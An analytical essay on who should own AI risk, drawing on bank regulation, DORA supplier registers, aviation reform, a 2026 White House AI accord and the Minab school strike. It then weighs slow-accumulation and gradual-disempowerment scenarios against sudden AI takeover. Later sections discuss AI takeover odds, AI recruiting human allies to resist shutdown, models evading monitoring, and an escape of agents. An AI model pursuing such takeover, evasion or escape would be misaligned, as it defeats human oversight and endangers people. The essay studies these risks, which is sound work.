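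A central AI risk officer or committee can see this, because every purchase goes through it. It could have stopped the sequence by asking whether the checking tool and the drafting tool ran on the same model. But its members would be unlikely to know the old earnings rule or notice a retirement in the claims team. A committee that meets for two hours a month also has only 36 minutes a year for each of 40 deployments, or less than two minutes for each of the 780 pairs of deployments. Some committees can only advise, so they have a duty and some information but no authority. The published frameworks of AI companies similarly name nobody with a clear power to narrow a model's use.

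An outside regulator or auditor doesn't share the office's budget or targets, and can compare many offices. If 30 offices used the same drafting model, each might receive a few puzzling complaints about earnings, and only the regulator would see that they were all about the same sentence in the law. It may also be able to demand answers that a supplier would refuse a customer. Its main weakness is that it sees little of the office's daily work. An inspector who visits once a year has only a 42% chance of arriving during a particular five months, and one who reads only the paperwork would find four sound approvals. The tribunal judge was also an outsider, and could correct only one decision. Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to oversee the most advanced AI comes from building it, so outsiders fall further behind every year.

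The service manager seems the best owner for the benefits office's risk, because that job covers the staff, the tools and the payments. But the manager would need a central officer to report which tools share a model, and an outsider to check that decisions have not always put savings first. The central officer should own any risk that affects several services. The office should also decide in advance whose decision stands if the officer wants to stop a tool and the manager wants to keep it.

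### Named managers at banks

Banks have had rules on combined risks for longer than most organisations. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance (SR 11-7) on the mathematical models banks use to set prices and measure risk. They told banks to assess the risks of their models together as well as individually, because models can depend on one another, share data or assumptions, and fail at the same time. The benefits office's director could have checked for the same problems.

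The guidance didn't prevent a failure at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, nine months after regulators issued the guidance, a trading unit at the bank began using a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of its portfolio. The unit later lost about $6.2 billion. Nine months is a short time to change a large bank, so this is weak evidence against the guidance. It does show that a bank can have a duty to examine its models and still accept a convenient result from one of them.

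Britain went further by assigning responsibility to individuals. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the *senior managers regime*, which began in 2016, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can punish a manager if something goes wrong in an area they are responsible for and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has also expected banks to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk if they use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

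The PRA has used the regime against someone who owned a risk spread across many suppliers. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers then could not use their accounts. The supplier that built the system depended on other companies, and TSB had not done enough to find out whether they were ready. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed the outsourcing properly. He had far more control than a caseworker with a stack of drafts, so he was not a moral crumple zone. But the regime was already two years old when the system failed, so naming an owner had not been enough to prevent the failure.

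When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, a large majority of firms said it had improved behaviour. Firms have some reason to tell their regulator this, and better behaviour is easier to claim than fewer failures. In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed cutting parts of the regime to reduce its costs.

### Registers of suppliers

A named manager can act on a shared weakness only if somebody has found it. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For critical work, the register must also cover important subcontractors, which is where a shared AI model would probably appear. Supervisors combine the registers to see which suppliers the whole financial system relies on.

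The registers are only as accurate as the firms' own records. In a voluntary trial run in 2024, about 1,000 firms submitted registers, and only 6.5% of the registers passed every data quality check. Many of the rest had only a few errors, but one wrong company name can hide the fact that two firms share a supplier.

In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors designated the first 19 "critical" suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier, recommend changes and penalise it for refusing to cooperate. They can't simply order it to change its product, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. That would amount to the removal test for a firm that depends heavily on the supplier.

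DORA deals with the right problem. A benefits office with such a register might have discovered the shared model. DORA is too recent for anyone to know whether it reduces the number or severity of failures. A fair test would compare how long similar firms take to recover from outages before and after they complete their registers.

### Aircraft makers after the 737 MAX

The failures around MCAS led Congress to pass the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a direct command from the pilot. The FAA has to approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees can face fines. The act therefore gives the people with authority the kind of information that the FAA lacked when its training specialists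 assessed the wrong version of MCAS.

The act also told the FAA to require *safety management systems*, which are formal procedures for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the reductions work. The FAA issued the rule in April 2024, and manufacturers' deadlines run into 2027. Each company has to name an "accountable executive" who controls its money and staff and has final authority over its operations. This role comes close to the definition of a risk owner, because the law gives the executive both duty and authority, and the rest of the system is meant to supply the executive with information.

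Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. Workers at its factory had removed four bolts and not put them back. The NTSB found that the voluntary system was inadequate and had lacked formal FAA oversight. This could mean that safety management systems don't work, or only that voluntary ones don't. Manufacturers haven't run the mandatory version long enough to tell which is right.

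The 2020 act created an expert panel, which found a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. The panel started work well before the blowout but did not report until late February 2024, about seven weeks after it. The law did produce a warning from outside the company, but too late for this flight.

### The White House accord

AI developers now have a voluntary arrangement with some of the same parts. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

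1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks into systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

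The accord had no dates at first. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

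The board committee comes closest to owning the risk. It has a duty to see that problems get fixed, and the other three layers send it information. Mascellino mentions no power to stop a release. A board could presumably stop one anyway, but a committee may hesitate to do so without clear instructions. The timetable is also weak, because companies must hire auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards those auditors would check, and Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

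Nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The companies will also choose their own auditors. Companies usually choose their financial auditors too, but the law backs those auditors. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who aren't funded by the developers, don't need a developer's permission to see its models, and can publish what they find. They compare such evaluators to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry.

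A government body could do some of this work, but it needs independence too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement might get warnings to powerful people faster, but it might also make staff reluctant to send unwelcome ones.

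Even a strict version of the accord would not have helped the benefits office, because the danger came from how one customer combined four products. The accord covers companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, and an auditor checking for hacking or chemical weapons risks would have found nothing to flag in the model behind the drafting tool.

### The strike on Minab

A hard recent case of divided responsibility comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

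Nobody seriously disputes that missiles destroyed the school, and there is strong evidence that they were American, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two unnamed officials who said a preliminary US military inquiry had found that the United States carried out the strike. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported the same conclusion. Trump had suggested in March that Iran was responsible. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

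Accounts of the causes come mostly from unnamed officials and could be wrong or self-serving. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation. US databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and the school had its own website. One analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

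Staff then put the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform that uses AI to help select targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records, although it is not clear why. If Bloomberg's account is right, people trusted a check that did not exist, much as the nurse at UCSF trusted the bar-code scanner. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, however, CNN's sources say that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true of different people or different software.

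Torpey reports that a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. According to two people who know Palantir's contracts, the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials similarly say the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do.

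The New York Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that AI's role was still unresolved in October.

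If the press reports are accurate, several people or organisations had part of what an owner needs, and none had all of it.

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who noticed changes | Information | A connection to the targeting database |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | A duty to protect civilians | Staff (one person, down from ten) and a chance to review the site |
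| Palantir | The ability to add checks to Maven | Any duty, by its own account, to find bad intelligence |
| Anthropic | Control over how it trained Claude | Knowledge of how the military had used it |
| Whoever approved the strike | Duty and authority | Up-to-date information, and perhaps time |

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person approving 1,000 targets in turn over a day would have less than a minute and a half for each. Many people would have shared the work and some would have started earlier, but Bloomberg's sources say the pace left less time to confirm targets. "A human made the final decision" is therefore a weak assurance unless we know what that human saw and how long they had. It could also make a junior officer a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

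The law assigns responsibility more clearly than the table does. The UN mission held that the United States had to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that its failure "went beyond mere negligence". A state can't escape that duty by dividing the work among contractors and databases. But legal responsibility did not lead anyone to see the 2019 note in February.

AI may also have made little difference. A similar error happened without AI in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three people. Intelligence staff had picked the wrong building, and the databases meant to catch such mistakes had the embassy at an old address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target beforehand, but they did not stop the strike. Maven may have made this kind of error more likely by letting staff do in minutes what used to take hours,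 but only the Pentagon's full findings could show whether it did.

### Whether more oversight makes things worse

Dekker's work gives a reason to be careful about adding an overseer, the natural response to cases like these. At Alaska Airlines, official approval made each longer greasing interval look safe. Barkett and colleagues similarly worry that if people can lose their margin for error while following every rule, new rules and accountability mechanisms are unlikely to be enough on their own.

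Adding a second review can let more problems through if the first reviewers become less careful. Suppose the teams that buy AI tools catch 80% of serious problems before a tool goes live, so 20% get through. The organisation then adds a committee that catches half of whatever reaches it. If the teams stay as careful as before, only 10% get through. But if they rely on the committee and catch only half themselves, 25% get through, which is worse than having no committee. The committee helps only if the teams still catch more than 60%.

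The opposite danger is that nobody acts, as with the audit at Bhopal. After the strike on Minab, Palantir reportedly added a feature to Maven that checks for out-of-date or contradictory intelligence, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If that is true, the check was feasible, but apparently nobody had the job of asking for it before the strike.

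Dekker's argument is therefore a stronger objection to adding reviewers than to naming owners. Giving the benefits manager a budget for experienced staff and the power to refuse a tool does not add a layer of review. Barkett and colleagues likewise want safety staff to be able to delay or halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and want every formal objection to get a written reply. These changes give more power to people who already have the information.

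An organisation can also test its overseers before relying on them. The benefits office could submit a fictional proposal for a checking tool that runs on the same model as the drafting tool, and see whether any reviewer stops it. If the reviewers approve it, the office should find out what each of them thought the others were checking before it appoints another reviewer.

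## Whether slow accumulation could end in catastrophe

When the benefits office underpaid 3,000 households, the banks and courts around it still worked, and other offices could have lent it experienced staff. A whole society in the same position would have no outside staff to borrow. Some researchers think if AI made many institutions fragile at once, the result could be an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Others think societies adapt too well for that, or that people will suddenly lose control of AI long before slow damage adds up.

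### Two routes to catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. In the *decisive hypothesis*, the cause is one abrupt event, usually brought about by a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories and power stations to make more paperclips, and each takeover makes it harder to stop.

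Kasirzadeh thinks that researchers have neglected a slower route, which she calls the *accumulative hypothesis*. It has four premises:

1. AI causes many disruptions, none of them catastrophic alone.
2. These disruptions leave markets, governments and public trust less able to recover from the next shock.
3. The disruptions make one another worse faster than people can repair the damage.
4. A further shock then causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

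Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

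Kasirzadeh's story doesn't fit her hypothesis well. She writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the blackouts on three continents in her story would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The story better supports the weaker claim that a large attack does more harm to a society already in trouble.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that develops slowly, without a sudden final event. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers, whose pay has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI could do nearly all of this work, institutions would lose one of their main reasons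 to look after people.

Suppose a government raises £80 billion of its £100 billion revenue from workers. If half of them went on strike for a year, it would lose 40% of that. Some years later, AI companies pay £190 billion in tax and workers pay £10 billion, so the same strike would cost the government only 2.5% of its revenue. Workers have kept the right to strike, but ministers have much less reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil, which need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to them.

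Some researchers expect gradual dependence on AI to cause harm through culture as well. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how much it harmed people.

Changes in the economy, culture and the state could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money lobbying for more of it. Even a remedy in one area can move the problem to another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

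Unlike the 737 MAX crashes, gradual disempowerment doesn't require anything to break. Every AI system could do what its owner asked while the economy grew quickly. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they may be unable to afford food or energy because AI systems outcompete them for resources. Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on whether people could regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back.

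### Damage and repair

AI has already caused disruptions. In November 2026, Linford's *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* reported that bank executives and the US National Security Agency had privately told Congress about recent outages, which they blamed on rushed fixes to software flaws that AI had found.

It is less clear that disruptions leave a society weaker, because people often prepare better after a failure. For example, Congress tightened the rules on aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is towards greater fragility.

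In a simple model, ten new problems appear every year and people fix half of those outstanding, so the number outstanding settles at 20. If each outstanding problem also causes an average of 0.4 new ones a year, the number settles at 100. If each causes 0.6, it grows without limit. As in the models of overloaded reviewers, a small change in a rate can turn a large but stable number of problems into one that keeps growing. Nobody has measured these rates for a society, so the third premise is a guess.

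Past shocks give some reason for optimism. Kasirzadeh cites COVID-19 to show how quickly trouble now spreads around the world. But the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines within a year, and the world economy passed its pre-pandemic size in 2021, though millions of people had died by then. Earlier civilisations also collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that they were much less connected than ours, which is true, but connections can also help societies recover.

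Kulveit and colleagues have a better reason to distrust the historical record. Nineteenth-century factory workers could win shorter hours partly because factories needed them. If AI removes that need, past reforms may be a poor guide to future ones. This argument is weaker for blackouts and market crashes, since engineers would still have reason to restore power even if workers had no political influence.

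### Failures in several sectors at once

Suppose that electricity, banking and hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that lasts for months. If the failures are independent, all three will happen in the same year about once in a million years. But if a flaw in shared software also has a 0.1% chance per year of disabling all three, they will fail together about once in a thousand years. Nearly all the risk of a general collapse therefore comes from shared causes.

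Sectors do share causes of failure. The CrowdStrike update disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day, but most recovered within days. For a collapse to be permanent, the failure would also have to disable whatever people need for repairs. For example, a blackout might stop the phones that engineers use to coordinate restarting the grid. That would slow recovery, but it would be far from making it impossible. Kasirzadeh's fourth premise is the weakest, at least for a collapse that leaves most people alive and able to work.

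### A society has no original design

Anyone could compare Alaska Airlines' greasing interval with the manufacturer's original advice, but there is no similar standard for what share of income should go to workers or how complicated the law should be. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, but they acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging the results. For example, a fall in the share of income that goes to wages might mean that people have lost power, or that they own the machines and have chosen to work less.

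Moving away from an old norm can also be an improvement, as it was when women won the vote. The idea of drift is therefore more useful for particular safeguards with a written standard, such as a limit on how long a court may take to hear an appeal. Applied to a whole society, it is as hard to disprove as Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

### Who would lose power

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that somebody would still receive the income from AI, by default the people who own companies and other assets. Governments could tax any income that went to AI systems themselves. Power would then be concentrated in a few people, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. The reply estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI (roughly, AI that does what people want) is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or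 a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The reply also argues that people can respond to a slow danger as it appears, with help from AI and very strong reasons to act. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, similarly expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. In *gradual disempowerment*, an online discussion of the original paper, one reader asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed the hungry instead of serving the machines.

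These are strong objections to the idea that everyone would end up powerless. They are less reassuring for someone with no savings whose wages have disappeared and whose income depends on the goodwill of a few owners and officials. Elections might not help much either if AI systems draft the laws, and voters and politicians rely on other AI systems to explain them.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive bottleneck. It predicts that as they delegate more to AI, people will lose the ability to challenge decisions, until nobody can reverse the process. Each step is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies give only mixed evidence that people lose even a narrow skill for long. A decline in citizens' ability to challenge a government would be even harder to measure.

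### The case for adaptation

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations test a new system on less critical work before trusting it with important decisions. They take inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust extremely seriously, but think such risks are unlikely to be existential.

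They want governments to build *resilience*, which means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, support for a free press and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because this would create single points of failure and concentrate power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and announced a research organisation to study how society can adapt.

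Most of these measures would be worth taking even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the pace of change, and their forecast is less secure than the case for the measures. Few British businesses yet rate AI tools as highly important, which fits slow adoption. But the accumulative hypothesis is also about slow change, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. Testing on less critical work helps only if the tests reveal the danger, and all four of the benefits office's tools passed their tests. Tests can also be dangerous, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

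In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

### The danger of a sudden takeover

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks such a break could come very soon. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). A person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

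In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, published the same month, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He worries that AI companies could not keep such a system secure if they delayed its release, and that their methods of assessing risk are too immature to show when things are going wrong.

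Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2019 essay in which Christiano argued that sudden disempowerment was unlikely and described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" instead. Because he has not always emphasised sudden danger, his current view deserves particular attention, though the numbers are still one expert's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all such estimates lack a sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. Their argument is a good reason to distrust the difference between 10% and 5%, but not to treat the risk as zero.

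Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues are even more pessimistic. In *The Problem* (2025), they say that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

If sudden loss of control is this likely, it should take priority over slow decline. If the risk of a takeover were a constant 10% a year, which Christiano does not predict, the chance of reaching 2040 without one would be only about 23%. Most of the futures in which Kasirzadeh's scenario could happen would already have ended in a takeover.

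### How the two dangers could combine

Slow damage could also make a sudden takeover easier. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system tries to seize control, and a 20% chance that people fail to stop it if it does. The risk of a takeover is then 2%. If heavy dependence on AI raises the chance of failure to 60%, the risk of a takeover rises to 6%, even though the AI is no more likely to try. The manager at the benefits office faced a small version of this problem, because suspending the drafting tool would have delayed payments to people who needed them.

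Distrust could have a similar effect. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between them. If a government tried to shut the system down, people might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power. A society that had already lost trust in its institutions would find it harder to tell which.

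This combined danger seems more plausible than a permanent collapse from small disruptions alone, because the slow damage doesn't have to be irreversible. However, the damage adds to the danger only if people would otherwise have had a real chance of stopping the AI. If a superintelligence would win almost every time, as Bensinger and colleagues believe, better preparation would make little difference, and the only reliable protection would be not to build it yet.

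*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that slow decline would still matter if people avoided a sudden takeover, and that no one has proposed a good solution.

### What to watch for

Some observations over the next few years would favour one view over another.

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions accumulate until society collapses | Similar outages spread to more sectors and take longer to repair | Repairs get faster as the use of AI grows |
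| Institutions gradually stop serving people | Governments respond less to voters as they rely less on taxing wages | Voters still win expensive policies that AI companies oppose |
| Society adapts | AI improves quickly, but organisations hand over critical work slowly and fix problems first | Organisations hand over critical work within months of a new model's release |
| People suddenly lose control | AI speeds up its own development, and models evade monitoring in real use | Progress slows for years, or methods of control keep working on much more capable models |
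| Slow damage makes a takeover easier | Officials see that a system is dangerous but leave it running because too much depends on it | Officials can switch off critical systems without serious harm |

Some of this evidence would be more informative than the rest. A year without a takeover would barely count against Christiano, who gives that outcome about a 90% chance. Wages can also fall as a share of income for reasons unrelated to AI. Repair times are probably the easiest evidence to collect, because outages are common and regulators could require companies to report how long each one lasted and whether staff could work without the system.
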